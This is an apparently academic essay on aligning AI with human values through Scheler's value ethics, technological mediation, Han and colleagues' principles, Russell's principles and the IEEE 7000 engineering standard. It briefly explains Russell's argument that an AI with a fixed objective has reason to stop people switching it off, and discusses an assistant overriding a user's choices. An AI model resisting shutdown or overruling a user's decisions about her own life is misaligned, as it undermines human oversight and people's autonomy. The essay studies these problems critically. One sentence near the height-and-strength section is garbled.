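# A Phenomenological Perspective on Aligning AI with Human Values

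## Scheler's ethics of value and the theory of technological mediation

AI value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, from design to use. Larsen and Dignum (2024), in *AI value alignment*, define it similarly but add that the values should be shared. Neither definition specifies what a human value is. Many alignment methods use preferences, meaning what people choose or would choose, to represent values. As Li (2026) points out, these methods tend to rely on the assumption that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values, and philosophers increasingly doubt this.

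Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values*, ask how AI can stay in line with human values from design through use. They draw on two theories from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, before any theory about them. One is the ethics of the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928), who thought that people know values through feeling. The other is technological mediation, the thesis that technologies shape how people perceive, act and value, and so are not neutral tools.

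### Scheler's objection to Kant

Scheler published *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* in two parts, in 1913 and 1916. The formalism in the title refers to Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant judged an action by whether the agent could will the rule behind it as a law for everyone. This test depends on the form of the rule, not on what anyone happens to want or enjoy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), Scheler sided with Kant against utilitarianism and any other ethics that aims at happiness. He also agreed that ethics needs an a priori basis, one that holds whatever the consequences. But he objected that a universal rule is too abstract to capture what an obligation is like for the person who has it. A woman sitting with her dying father, for example, feels that she herself owes it to him to be there, rather than that anyone in her position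 ought to be.

A Kantian would answer that a general rule may mention fathers and daughters, and that its generality stops people from making exceptions in their own favour. If Scheler gives up that safeguard, he needs another, and he looked for it in the content of values. His theory is therefore called material value ethics, where "material" means having content. Kelly (2008), in *Material Value-Ethics*, describes it as an ethics founded on what we can grasp by intuition in values such as trust, utility and friendship.

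### Values, goods and value feeling

A value, for Scheler, is a quality such as beauty or usefulness, and a good is a thing that bears it. An oak is a good, and its beauty is a value. Goods change and perish, but Scheler held that values do not. If my friend betrays me, I have lost a good, but the value of friendship is unchanged. Drozdek (2013), in *Scheler*, quotes Scheler's claim that values exist independently of the particular beings who feel them, and calls their status "curious". The Stanford Encyclopedia's account is milder. It holds that beauty is no more in a painting's canvas than redness is in a tricycle, and that it appears only in the act of valuing. The two accounts are compatible if our access to values depends on us but their existence does not. Even then, Scheler is committed to qualities that would exist even if nothing bore them, which many philosophers will find hard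 to accept.

Scheler held that we know values through value feeling, an act of feeling in which a person grasps a value directly. Some English-language writers call it value-ception, on the model of perception. We see that a painting is beautiful as immediately as we see its colours, without inferring one from the other. Scheler also held that we feel an object's value first, so that it attracts or repels us before we have worked out what it is. Unlike a vague low mood, these feelings are about something. Following the philosopher Franz Brentano, he argued that we feel a positive value as something that ought to exist and a negative one as something that ought not to.

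Scheler thought that love and hate underlie all value feeling, and he understood them as movements. Someone who loves a person or a thing comes to find deeper value in it, while hate degrades its object. In Kelly's *Material ethics of value* (2011), a book on Scheler and his successor Nicolai Hartmann, love and hate form the highest of several levels of emotional life. A person's basic moral tenor comes below them, followed by sympathy and then the surrounding milieu. These levels affect how receptive someone is to values but do not determine what the values are, so a person from brutal surroundings may miss a value that is there.

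This allows Scheler to accept that value feelings can be mistaken, but he also needs a way to detect the mistakes. We can check what we see by walking closer or using a ruler, whereas a person who doubts a value feeling can apparently only feel again, more attentively. Vandervort Brettler (1970), in *The Function of Wertfühlen in Scheler's Theory of Value*, judged Scheler's proposals for weeding out illusory intuitions inadequate, and the same problem arises whenever two people's feelings conflict.

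For Scheler, only persons feel the call of values and their order, so only persons are ethically responsible. He kept Kant's idea that persons are ends in themselves but would not ground it in reason, which is the same in everybody. A person is the unity of his or her acts, such as loving, judging and perceiving, and carries them out in a style that nobody else shares. If we turn a person into an object of study, we lose what makes him or her a person. The deeper the value, the more individual the call. Scheler spoke of a good "for me", which is close to what people mean by a vocation.

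### The rank order of values

Scheler held that values fall into kinds, ranked in a fixed order. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five. The lowest is pleasure, such as the value of an ice cream. The second is utility, such as the value of a hammer. The third is vitality, which covers life and health, as in a sound pair of lungs. The fourth is culture, which other accounts call the spiritual, and it includes the beauty of a painting and the worth of a historical artefact. The highest is holiness, such as the value a religious icon has for a believer.

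Other accounts list four, leaving out utility, because Scheler treated the useful in the *Formalism* as always serving the agreeable, as the encyclopedia article *Stratification of emotional life (Scheler)* notes. On this view, a hammer is useful because it ultimately serves comfort or enjoyment. Hartmann, in *Moral Values*, the second volume of his *Ethics*, agreed that nothing is useful in itself but saw no reason why the end must be pleasure. A thing can also be useful for life, as a dialysis machine is, or for social and mental ends. If Hartmann is right, utility takes its importance from whatever it serves, and neither list has quite the right place for it.

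Scheler thought that people reveal the order of values when they make sacrifices. Someone who gives up a second helping of ice cream for the sake of health feels that health is the higher value. Scheler called the act of feeling one value to be higher than another "preferring", and he thought it came before choosing. We can choose only between actions, but we can prefer good weather to bad without doing anything about it. Each person has a characteristic way of preferring, which Scheler called an ethos, and it may not match the true order.

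To show that the order is more than habit, Scheler offered marks by which to recognise a higher value. Hartmann counts five:

- **Duration.** Higher values are more enduring. This concerns the value, not the thing that bears it, since a fragile manuscript may have a higher value than a gold bar. Nobody can sincerely promise to love someone for a fortnight, whereas a thing can be pleasant for ten minutes and no more.
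- **Indivisibility.** People who share a loaf each get less of it. People who share a symphony do not.
- **Foundation.** Scheler held that lower values depend on higher ones, as the useful depends on the agreeable.
- **Depth of fulfilment.** Depth differs from intensity. Satisfaction in material goods can be intense and still shallow, while the enjoyment of art can be fleeting and deep.
- **Independence of a particular kind of sensibility.** Pleasure means something only to beings with senses, and vital values only to living organisms. Moral values do not depend on anyone's make-up in this way.

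Hartmann thought the third mark had the dependence backwards. If the value of life rested on spiritual value, it would be hard to understand why killing is so grave even where there is hardly any spiritual life to destroy. He considered it metaphysical speculation to make spiritual values depend in turn on religious ones. His more practical objection was that the whole list is too crude. The marks show that moral values stand higher than biological ones, which everybody already knew, but they do little to rank honesty against truthfulness or goodwill. Depth helps somewhat, and Hartmann hoped for more from Dietrich von Hildebrand's idea that every value has one fitting emotional response, so that nobody who understands a great work of art would call it merely "neat". Even so, he expected our table of values to remain fragmentary, and he allowed that quite different values may share a rank.

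Scheler deliberately left moral good and evil out of his ranking of values. A person does good in bringing about higher or positive values, and evil in acting for lower ones at their expense. A swimmer who gives up an afternoon's pleasure to pull a child from the water aims to save the child's life. Goodness belongs to the swimmer and the act, and is not a further aim. For the same reason, Scheler counted it as evil to reduce a person to a source of pleasure or utility. Hartmann also tied moral values to persons, and stressed that they presuppose other kinds of goods. If the things a thief steals were worth nothing, an honest man would be no better than the thief. Unlike Scheler, Hartmann also ranked the moral values themselves, with justice low and personal love near the top.

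### The objection from disagreement

People and cultures rank things differently. Scheler argued that they differ over which values particular goods bear, while the order of the values stays the same. A cow may be sacred to a Hindu and a source of income to a rancher, yet both can accept that the holy deserves preference over the useful.

The reply works for the many cases of this kind, where what looks like disagreement about values is disagreement about the facts or about what a thing means in a way of life. But some disputes concern the order of values itself. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the doctor fully understands that the refusal is sacred to the patient but still thinks life should come first. The cow example does not help here, because both know what is at stake and rank the values differently.

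Scheler had a second argument for this harder case, which Hartmann developed. He held that the order of values never changes, but that people are only partly aware of it, so their rules for preferring one value to another change through history. The followers of every morality grasp part of the order and mistake it for the whole. Resentment can distort their view further by leading them to disparage a value they cannot attain. Hartmann even argued that the historical variety of moralities confirms that an objective order exists, because anyone who criticises one ranking assumes that there is a better one.

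That last step does not follow, because a critic may suppose that a better ranking exists and be mistaken. We should expect moral outlooks to vary whether people see parts of a single order or there is no such order. To tell which is the case, we would need a way to decide whose feeling is clouded, and Scheler's account is weakest here. His reply does show that variation among goods does not refute his account, but it gives someone who ranks life above the holy no reason to reconsider.

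### Hartmann on height and strength

Hartmann's own revision does more to change how one would use the theory. He noticed that the height of a value is a poor guide to how bad it is to violate it. Murder is the gravest crime, yet respecting other people's lives is no great moral achievement and does not compare with friendship or love. Theft is worse than ill will, though property is a much lower value than benevolence. Heroism deserves admiration, but we do not despise people who fail to be heroes, whereas we more or less take trustworthiness for granted and find a breach of trust revolting.

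Hartmann concluded that values differ in strength as well as height, and that lower values are usually stronger. Violating a lower value is more serious than violating a higher one, although fulfilling the higher one earns more merit.

Hartmann pictured each value and its opposite as the two ends of a scale, with all the scales crossing a common zero line of indifference. If every scale had the same length, each gain in a value's height above the line would mean an equal loss in the gravity of the offence against it. Almost the whole scale of honesty lies below the line, since stealing is criminal and not stealing earns little credit, whereas almost the whole scale of a universal love for mankind lies above it. Hartmann granted that the scales vary in length, so the relation holds only roughly, and he thought it did not hold at all between values of nearly equal rank.

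He explains that people can realise higher values only where the lower ones are reasonably secure. A hungry man loses his taste for spiritual enjoyments, and cultural life collapses when the legal order does. Lower values therefore take priority, although the higher ones give life its meaning. This also explains why the strictest moral commandments tend to be prohibitions, and why no one can command personal love.

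Morality then makes two demands, to protect the lower values and to pursue the higher ones, and they can conflict. Hartmann called this the fundamental ethical antinomy and doubted whether human insight could ever resolve it. Kelly treats the wider issue as central to this whole tradition: *The phenomenology of value* (2011), a chapter of his book, turns on whether values form a unified structure or contain contradictions that nobody can remove. For practical purposes Hartmann seems to me*

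an* that nobody should read Scheler's order as a list of priorities. A city that let its water supply fail in order to finish a concert hall would be serving the higher value and doing wrong.

### Technological mediation

Scheler and Hartmann wrote as if nothing came between a person and values, but the theory of technological mediation starts from the devices that usually do. The American philosopher Don Ihde set out its basic ideas in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), where he distinguished several relations between people, technologies and the world. We look through a pair of glasses and forget them, but we have to read a thermometer, which shows how cold it is without making us feel the cold. We deal with a cash machine almost as we would with another person, while central heating works in the background. Ihde argued that each of these devices strengthens some aspects of experience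 and weakens others. A telephone, for example, lets us hear someone across an ocean but not see their face.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended the theory of technological mediation from perception to action and morality in *What Things Do* (2005) and *Moralizing Technology* (2011). His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. It shows the fetus apart from the mother's body and measures it against norms of development, so that the fetus appears as a possible patient. If the scan suggests a serious condition, the parents may have to decide whether to end the pregnancy, and declining the scan has become a decision too. The technology changes what they are responsible for and what they have to weigh, even though nobody has told them what to value. Bergamin and Roeser (2025), in *Technological Mediation of Emotional Practices*, apply the approach to emotional life,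 using AI in healthcare as their case. This matters for followers of Scheler because they hold that people grasp values through feeling.

Ihde called his approach postphenomenology to distinguish it from classical phenomenology. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, looked for the essential structures of experience, and Scheler hoped to grasp the essence of things by suspending our ordinary practical attitude toward them. Ihde drew more on American pragmatism, and he gave up the search for fixed essences to study particular devices in use. Verbeek added that relations with technology partly shape both people and their world, so there is no original experience free of its influence to recover.

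The two theories are hard to combine. Scheler's order of values is supposed to stay the same whatever people build, whereas Kudina (2024), in *Moral hermeneutics and technology*, treats morality as something that can change with its material surroundings, and examines how technologies mediate the meaning of human values. A follower of Scheler could accept that technologies change which goods people have and how clearly they feel the values those goods bear, while maintaining that the values themselves do not change. That would make the theories consistent, but only with a weaker mediation thesis than Kudina's. If the meaning of a value such as privacy changes with the devices people use, a designer cannot decide once, at the start, what privacy requires and then build to it.

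## The argument of Han, Kelly, Nikou and Svee, 2020 to 2022

Han, Nikou and Svee work in information systems, the field that studies how people and organisations use computing. Kelly is a philosopher who had already published on Scheler and Hartmann. Han, Kelly and colleagues first brought the two theories together in a 2020 conference paper, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence Alignment with Human Values*. They looked at how leading information systems journals treated AI, introduced Scheler and mediation theory, and proposed to build "a common principle of human values".

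For *Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment Principles* (2021), Han and Nikou searched for original studies in English, published between 2000 and 2020, that matched terms such as "artificial intelligence AND human value". They retrieved 327 articles, excluded 302 that were duplicates or failed their criteria, and read the other 25 in full. None treated AI and human values in the way they had in mind, and most dealt with technical problems. A few came closer, such as a 2003 article in which Glezer argued that software agents that schedule meetings often interfere with people's ability to say how much control they want to keep.

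Han and Nikou's search supports only a narrower conclusion, that information systems journals had seldom discussed AI in terms of "human value". They left out articles that focused mainly on ethical issues and required an exact match to their search terms, so they would have missed a study of privacy or fairness that never used that phrase.

By 2022, Han and colleagues had started from research on AI itself instead of their own field's journals, and had replaced the single common principle with a set of common principles for understanding AI value alignment. They also reached a conclusion they had not announced in 2020, that designers can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the "stable life tasks" that AI systems will perform.

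### Why start with a theory of value

Han and Nikou take up the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that the question of how to align a machine with human values has no clear meaning yet, because philosophers have not settled what those values are. Sutrop (2020), whom they also cite, separates the technical challenge of encoding values in AI from the normative challenge of deciding which values, and whose, to encode. Sutrop worries that developers underestimate the normative challenge because they expect our real purposes to be easy to identify.

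More recently, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) made the same complaint in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They argue that alignment researchers have no concrete theory of human values and have borrowed one from economics without saying so. They think translating alignment into utility theory narrows the range of values researchers can align AI with. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes someone prefers, so it puts relief from pain, a good joke and a religious vow on one scale.

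In Scheler's theory, pleasure and holiness are different kinds of value, and no amount of pleasure adds up to holiness. People also have an obligation to realise positive values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that the 2022 article describes this as a "calling", an "ought to do". A utility function can't represent this obligation because it records that someone wants a thing, not whether the thing is worth wanting.

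McKinlay and colleagues also take from the article a political worry about "moral paralysis". A few developers may set the values in a powerful AI, with serious effects on people who do not share them. An objective order of values would help in principle, because it would replace the developers' own tastes as the standard. But somebody would still have to say what the order is, and Scheler left no agreed way to decide whose feeling is clouded.

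### Russell's principles and the authors' version

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for safe AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell relies on the machine's uncertainty about its objective for safety. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. If the machine treats its estimate as possibly wrong, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has made a mistake. Russell therefore rejects "putting in values". Designers are unlikely to get the values exactly right, and an error could be catastrophic.

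Han and Nikou word the principles differently. Their first, a principle of altruism, is that AI should maximise the realisation of human values, meaning what "we" would "prefer our life to be like". Their second, a law of humility, is that AI does not know these values at the outset but may learn them by observing behaviour. The labels and the definition come from Russell's 2017 TED talk. Russell spoke of values there too, but explained that he meant only what people would prefer. The change of wording from preferences to values makes less difference than a reader of Scheler might expect, because the definition still rests on preference.

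Han and Nikou depart from Russell's book mainly in their third principle. They move his point about behaviour into the law of humility and replace it with a demand that people learn to be better persons, "or, perhaps, simpler". Russell had ended his talk by hoping for something like this, but Han and Nikou make it a condition of alignment because, they argue, AI may learn from us and so we need to behave well.

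Russell replies that a machine that studies behaviour to find out what people want need not copy that behaviour, just as a criminologist need not become a criminal. This reply works for the machine he proposes, but less well for a language model, because this kind of AI system begins by learning to imitate text that people have written. A follower of Scheler has a further reason to ask for better people, because even a perfect record of someone's preferences will be a poor guide to what is valuable if their feeling for values is dull or distorted.

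Han and Nikou also want programmers to make certain "essential value-goods" primary "where and when needed", including safety, healthcare, food and shelter, and meaningful work. This looks like putting values into the machine, which Russell warns against. The two positions are more similar if "primary" means a strong starting assumption, such as that nearly everybody wants to be safe. They still differ when someone persistently acts against that assumption, because Russell's machine would eventually revise its estimate for that person and a machine with a fixed priority would not.

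### A finite set of values for stable tasks

The conclusion about finite values seems to rest on the assumptions that the values do not change and that an AI system has a fixed job. Designers could then list the values that matter for that job and work out what each one requires there. The makers of an insulin pump have to think about health and about patients' say over their own bodies, but they can leave out beauty.

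The article uses duelling, an example McKinlay and colleagues repeat, to show how a constant value might be adapted. Men once fought duels when someone threatened their honour. Many countries now forbid duelling, yet we still understand honour as a value and practise it differently. This fits Scheler's view that goods and customs vary while values stay the same. But duellists risked their lives for honour, which most people today would think foolish. People seem to have changed how they rank honour against life, as well as how they express it, and a designer who adapted only the expression would miss the change in ranking.

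The word "finite" also needs care, because Scheler's four or five kinds of value can contain infinitely many values, just as a few kinds of number contain infinitely many numbers. Hartmann, who tried harder than anyone to list the values, expected the list to remain fragmentary. This hardly matters for the insulin pump, which needs only a short list.

The idea of stable life tasks suits the AI of a medical device or a lift better than it suits a chatbot, which has no settled job. The same language model may draft a will and advise on a divorce. Ahmed and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of such general-purpose models, so nobody can reach a final state of full alignment by working through them.

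One could attach values to roles instead of tasks. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) propose aligning AI systems with normative standards that suit their social roles, including the role of a general-purpose assistant. A human secretary also does many different tasks under fairly steady standards of discretion and honesty. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, and what people agree on may not match the order of values they have felt. Scheler's followers would have to show that the negotiators were responding to real values and not just striking a bargain.

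### Designers and users

Han, Kelly, Nikou and Svee also concluded in 2022 that technological mediation can foster alignment between designers and users. Designers build their idea of what matters into a device, and users adopt that idea, resist it or put the device to another use. If designers learn from these responses, they and the users can come to understand each other better than they would through a list of requirements.

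According to McKinlay and colleagues, Han and colleagues also accept that it is nearly impossible to anticipate fully how a technology will influence people's actions and value systems. Alignment would then have to continue after release. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) takes a similar view. It criticises methods that treat users as passive recipients of values chosen beforehand, and describes alignment as something that happens in interaction.

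The hopeful version of mediation leaves out a problem. If a device shapes what its users value, they may end up agreeing with its designers because the device has changed them. A video service that trains people to want the next clip has, in one sense, satisfied its users. To call this misalignment, we need a standard other than agreement. Scheler's order of values could supply one, which is perhaps the best reason to combine his work with a theory of mediation, although the two fit together awkwardly.

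### An illustration: the home assistant

Suppose a woman with diabetes lives alone with an AI assistant that does her shopping, and most evenings she tells it to order sweets. This case shows how differently the approaches work.

A simple preference learner infers what she likes from her orders. Many such systems assume that people usually, though not always, choose the option they like better. In a common version, the probability that she picks sweets over fruit is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d measures how much more she likes sweets. If she orders sweets on nine evenings out of ten, d is ln 9, or about 2.2, whether she enjoys them or only craves them. The assistant keeps ordering sweets and may begin to suggest them before she asks.

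More careful preference learners are possible. Li distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. If the woman has told her doctor that she wants to lower her blood sugar, an assistant that knows this has evidence that her orders don't fully reflect what she wants. Russell's machine could use this evidence too, since he is concerned with how people would prefer their lives to go, not just with what they buy on a given night.

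A designer who followed Scheler would begin by ranking health above pleasure. On Scheler's account, a person who orders chocolate need not rank them the other way round. Preferring, in his sense, comes before choice, so she may feel quite clearly that health is higher and still order the chocolate.

The assistant still can't decide what to do from the ranking alone, because the ranking orders values and a bag of sweets is a good. If she takes insulin and her blood sugar has fallen too low, she needs sugar quickly, and refusing her would be dangerous. If the sweets are for her granddaughter's birthday, they have more to do with affection than with appetite. The assistant has to know what the sweets are for before it can apply the ranking.

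Even if the assistant does know that this is an ordinary craving, it does not follow that it may refuse her. Ranking health above pleasure is a claim about values, and it does not entitle the assistant to make a decision about her own life for her. Scheler's own view of persons as ethically responsible ends in themselves is a reason for restraint, because an assistant that overrules her treats her as a body to be kept healthy.

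Some overriding may be defensible. McKinlay and colleagues discuss a study by Milli and colleagues in which people gave imperfect orders, and agents that tried to serve the people's underlying preferences outperformed agents that simply obeyed. But the benefit depends on identifying those preferences correctly, and McKinlay and colleagues add that someone must still consider whether overriding is ethical. It would be better to ask the woman, at a calm moment, whether she wants the assistant to say anything when she orders sweets, and then to follow her answer.

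Even this is not neutral. An assistant that shows her latest glucose reading beside the order makes her health more vivid to her, while one that shows a photograph of the chocolate makes it less so. Mediation theory is useful here because it helps the designer consider what the screen shows as well as the decision rule.

### Can a machine be aligned with values it does not feel?

Scheler held that only persons feel the call of values, which seems to rule out an AI aligned in his sense. Han and colleagues appear to accept part of this in their 2022 article. As McKinlay and colleagues report it, an AI would need to feel emotions to become independently value-aligned, because in material value ethics emotions are the only source of knowledge about values. The word "independently" leaves room for a division of labour in which people feel the values and machines carry out what follows from them.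 For example, a thermostat that can't feel cold can still keep a room comfortable if a person who can feel it sets the temperature.

The thermostat is an easy case, since a single number captures what the person wants. McKinlay and colleagues mention a care robot that may have to change its behaviour when it moves from a patient's room to one where a relative is waiting. Nobody can feel through every such situation beforehand, so the robot has to extend earlier human judgements to new cases. It might do this well, since a language model learns from an enormous record of what people have admired, regretted and forgiven, much as a colour-blind decorator can learn from others which colours clash. But a decorator who is unsure has to ask someone to look, and on Scheler's account the machine always depends on people in this way. Its alignment would be second-hand, and people would have to keep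 checking it.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Scheler. He argues that in practice we would have to align AI with beliefs about value, "not with value itself". If values exist and people's beliefs reflect them, aligning AI with those beliefs also brings it close to the values. Even if values do not exist, having AI follow a community's moral beliefs may be prudent, because it makes alignment with malicious goals less likely. On this view, an AI does not need to feel anything to behave well.

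I doubt a follower of Scheler would be wholly satisfied, because a machine aligned with a community's beliefs has the same blind spots as the community. Scheler's moral reformers feel values that those around them have missed, and a machine that only carries out existing judgements could not do this. That may be an acceptable loss, or even an advantage, since few people would want a shopping assistant to introduce new moral values.

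### Basic goods and the rank order

Another problem is that Han and Nikou want AI to put the essential value-goods of safety, food and shelter first, but Scheler ranks the values that such goods mainly bear, utility and vitality, below those of culture and holiness.

Hartmann's distinction between height and strength removes most of this tension, because lower values are usually stronger. "Primary" can then mean that a value should be protected first, even if it isn't the highest. The qualification "where and when needed" fits this reading, because food stops being urgent once everyone has eaten. In the home assistant's case, the designer's first duty would be to make sure the insulin never runs out.

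Some of the tension remains. Meaningful work is an odd thing to group with food and shelter, since people can live without it for years and its worth seems to lie in something higher than survival. Hartmann's rule is also only approximate, and it helps a designer decide what to prevent more than how much to promote. A camera in every room would make the woman with diabetes safer but leave her almost no privacy. A programmer who puts safety first has taken a side in what Hartmann called the fundamental ethical antinomy.

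The repair also creates a problem for the theory. Once strength decides what to protect first, designers can no longer use Scheler's ranking by height to settle the cases where they most need guidance. They would need a second ranking, by strength, and Han and Nikou's short list is at best the beginning of one.

### Reception

The fullest discussion of the 2022 article is in a review by McKinlay and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. They searched for computer science papers on value alignment up to November 2023, analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172, and studied 85 of these in full. A single coder sorted passages by theme. In the journal version, McKinlay and colleagues rank the 2022 article first for the number of passages on why and how researchers approach value alignment, and second for the number on values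 themselves.

These counts show that the article discusses both themes at length, not that other researchers have adopted its theory. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the papers took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has good empirical support and a structure that suits machines. Their own comparison of ethical theories covers consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, but not material value ethics. But they describe other accounts of values as under-explored and call the study of emotions in autonomous agents an "unexpected but intriguing avenue".

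McKinlay and colleagues come closest to a criticism when they discuss the "calling" of values. They contrast it with a point from another researcher, Waser, that we lack a good explanation of how values work, which makes them hard to use in dilemmas with no clear resolution. A machine that learned and imitated people's values would have the same difficulty. Scheler's order of values was meant to help with such dilemmas, but they do not examine whether it can.

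## How the IEEE 7000 standard uses Scheler's theory of value

While Han and colleagues were working out their principles, researchers in Vienna were turning Scheler's theory into instructions for engineers. Sarah Spiekermann, who studies information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, outlined a method called Value-based Engineering in a 2016 book. She then helped start IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. A working group of the engineers' association IEEE developed it from 2016 to 2021, with Spiekermann as vice-chair. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* describes it as the world's first standard for ethical systems engineering. Most of what follows comes from Spiekermann and her co-workers, who have an interest in the standard's success.

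The Vienna project and the 2022 article share a source, Kelly's 2011 book on Scheler and Hartmann, which Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) quote several times in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*. When they described the finished standard two years later, they cited neither Kelly nor Han and colleagues. The shared source is not evidence that either project influenced the other.

### Three layers of value

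Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain the theory using the example of an app for a fashion retailer's older customers that tracks their location in the store. Its core value is helpfulness. A core value is one that people want for its own sake and that is central to the system. Helpfulness appears in value qualities, such as reaching a sales assistant quickly or finding one's way around. A value disposition is a feature that lets a value appear or hinders it. In this app, a big green button that summons staff is the value disposition that makes these qualities possible.

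All three layers come from Scheler's *Formalism* and build on his distinction between a value and the thing that bears it. Engineers can build dispositions into an app, but not helpfulness itself, which is missing if nobody responds to the button. Engineers already think this way about security. They divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and support it with features such as encryption.

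In 2020 Spiekermann and Winkler also adopted the stronger claim that values hold a priori, as geometrical principles do. They wrote that a chief executive may consider privacy outdated but cannot change the fact that the value exists. The procedure does not depend on this claim, because a team can collect what people say about privacy and write requirements for it whether the value exists independently of everyone or is only something many people care about.

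### From values to system requirements

The team first describes where and how people will use the system, and brings in representatives of everyone it will affect, including people who never use it. In the store, shoppers without a smartphone might wait longer because staff keep running to the green button. A specialist called a Value Lead, who should understand both Scheler's ethics and the technology, guides the discussion.

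The participants then answer three questions, each drawn from an ethical theory. The first, from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, is which values the system would help or harm if people used it at scale. The second, from virtue ethics, is how the system would affect those people's character in the long run. The third, from duty ethics, is which personal maxims or priorities the team considers important enough to preserve in society. For the store app, the answers might include that it saves time, that it makes shoppers less patient with staff, and that nobody should be followed around a shop without agreeing to it. Where the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition.

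At this stage, these questions only prompt people to notice values, and none of the three theories is used to decide what to do. Scheler rejected utilitarianism and disagreed with Kant, but a follower of his could still welcome the questions, since a good one may draw someone's attention to a value that they then feel.

Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to start without a ready-made list of principles because a list may steer what they find. Their evidence comes from students who assessed the store's app. One group had read a list that included privacy, and they named privacy as the app's most important ethical challenge. Another group had no list but visited the store and talked to older customers. This group concluded that helpfulness mattered most, and that privacy became secondary for these customers once they got help in return for their location data.

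Only the second group met the customers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the list. It supports talking to people more than it supports abandoning lists. If the second group had also used a list, they might have asked the customers who else they would allow to see the data.

Next, the Value Lead groups the answers into clusters around core values. Remarks about anonymity, data security and unauthorised recording, for example, all belong to privacy. Counting how often each value comes up is one way to find the core values, but Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones. The Value Lead therefore has to use judgement and check the result with the participants.

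The team also uses law and philosophy to complete each cluster. Spiekermann and Winkler agree with Scheler that people have access to values through feeling, but they do not think feeling gives a full concept of a value. Someone who fears for her privacy may never think of the right to take her data to another company, which European data protection law includes. This correction to Scheler is sensible, but it means that feeling is no longer the final authority on what a value involves.

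Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters. The standard gives them seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own maxims.
4. It respects any ethical principles it has already announced.
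5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

They also check the ranking against the law and human rights agreements. In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann (2021) wrote that in the store, this check puts privacy ahead of help, even if the stakeholders had ranked help first. A year later, she and Winkler wrote more cautiously that privacy might come first, or might only rank high enough for the app to comply with the law.

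The team turns each core value and value quality into more specific "ethical value requirements". For the core value of privacy and the quality of informed consent, one requirement is that customers can find the information immediately and understand it without expertise. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the software. For example, the retailer has to employ enough staff to respond when someone presses the button.

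Where technology is needed, engineers ask what could prevent each requirement from being met, and derive system requirements from the answers. Suppose one requirement is that the retailer use location data only to bring help. One threat is that the app keeps tracking customers after they leave, so a system requirement might be that tracking stops when customers leave the store. When health or security is at stake, the engineers also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do. A numbered register links every system requirement to the value behind it, so that an auditor can later see why the team made a choice.

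### How many values do people find?

Spiekermann and Winkler also tried the method on a Viennese start-up's telemedicine platform. Patients would talk by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. The start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. Students who worked through the three questions found 54 possible harms and 63 benefits. Some saw that doctors who rate one another might become envious or dishonest, and that patients might lie on camera to get a sick note. In 2020 Spiekermann and Winkler had given higher figures, 214 negative and 253 positive, probably because they had not yet merged ideas that several people shared.

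They also report that each stakeholder in three case studies identified 16 to 19 values on average. The figures come from a study that Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) published in full in *The Power of Ethics*. In that study, 71 master's students in information systems each worked on one of three products. The students first drew up a product roadmap, which is a plan of the features a company intends to add, and some weeks later answered the three ethical questions. Bednar and Spiekermann counted the ideas that expressed a value, and in the second task they left out any that the same student or team had already had.

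| Product | Participants | Average value ideas in the roadmap | Average new value ideas from the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike courier app | 12 students | 3.92 | 19.42 |
| Smart teddy bear | 24 students | 4.37 | 16.12 |
| Telemedicine platform | 35 students in 18 teams | 7.72 | 18.89 |

The participants were students, not the people these products would affect, and the telemedicine average is per team, not per person. In response to the questions, they also identified about ten possible harms per participant or team, while the roadmaps contained none. The utilitarian question produced the most value ideas, but 44 of the 47 virtues came from the question about character. Almost none of the participants considered the environment.

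Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the student sample is a weakness and that everyone did the tasks in the same order. By the second task the students had already spent time on their product, and leaving out repeated ideas does not remove the benefit of practice. A bigger problem is that the students were asked outright for harms and values in the second task but not in the roadmap, so a large difference was almost bound to appear. Showing that the ethical theories helped would require a comparison group that simply listed harms and benefits. A long list may also miss the value that matters most, as Spiekermann and Winkler's own warning about frequent values suggests.

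### Ranking with and without Scheler's order

In 2020 Spiekermann and Winkler still used Scheler's rank order to settle conflicts between values. They worried that the telemedicine platform might sacrifice doctors' respect for one another for the sake of an efficient database. They argued that efficiency is the lower value because we can ask what it is good for, while nobody doubts that respect is worth having in itself.

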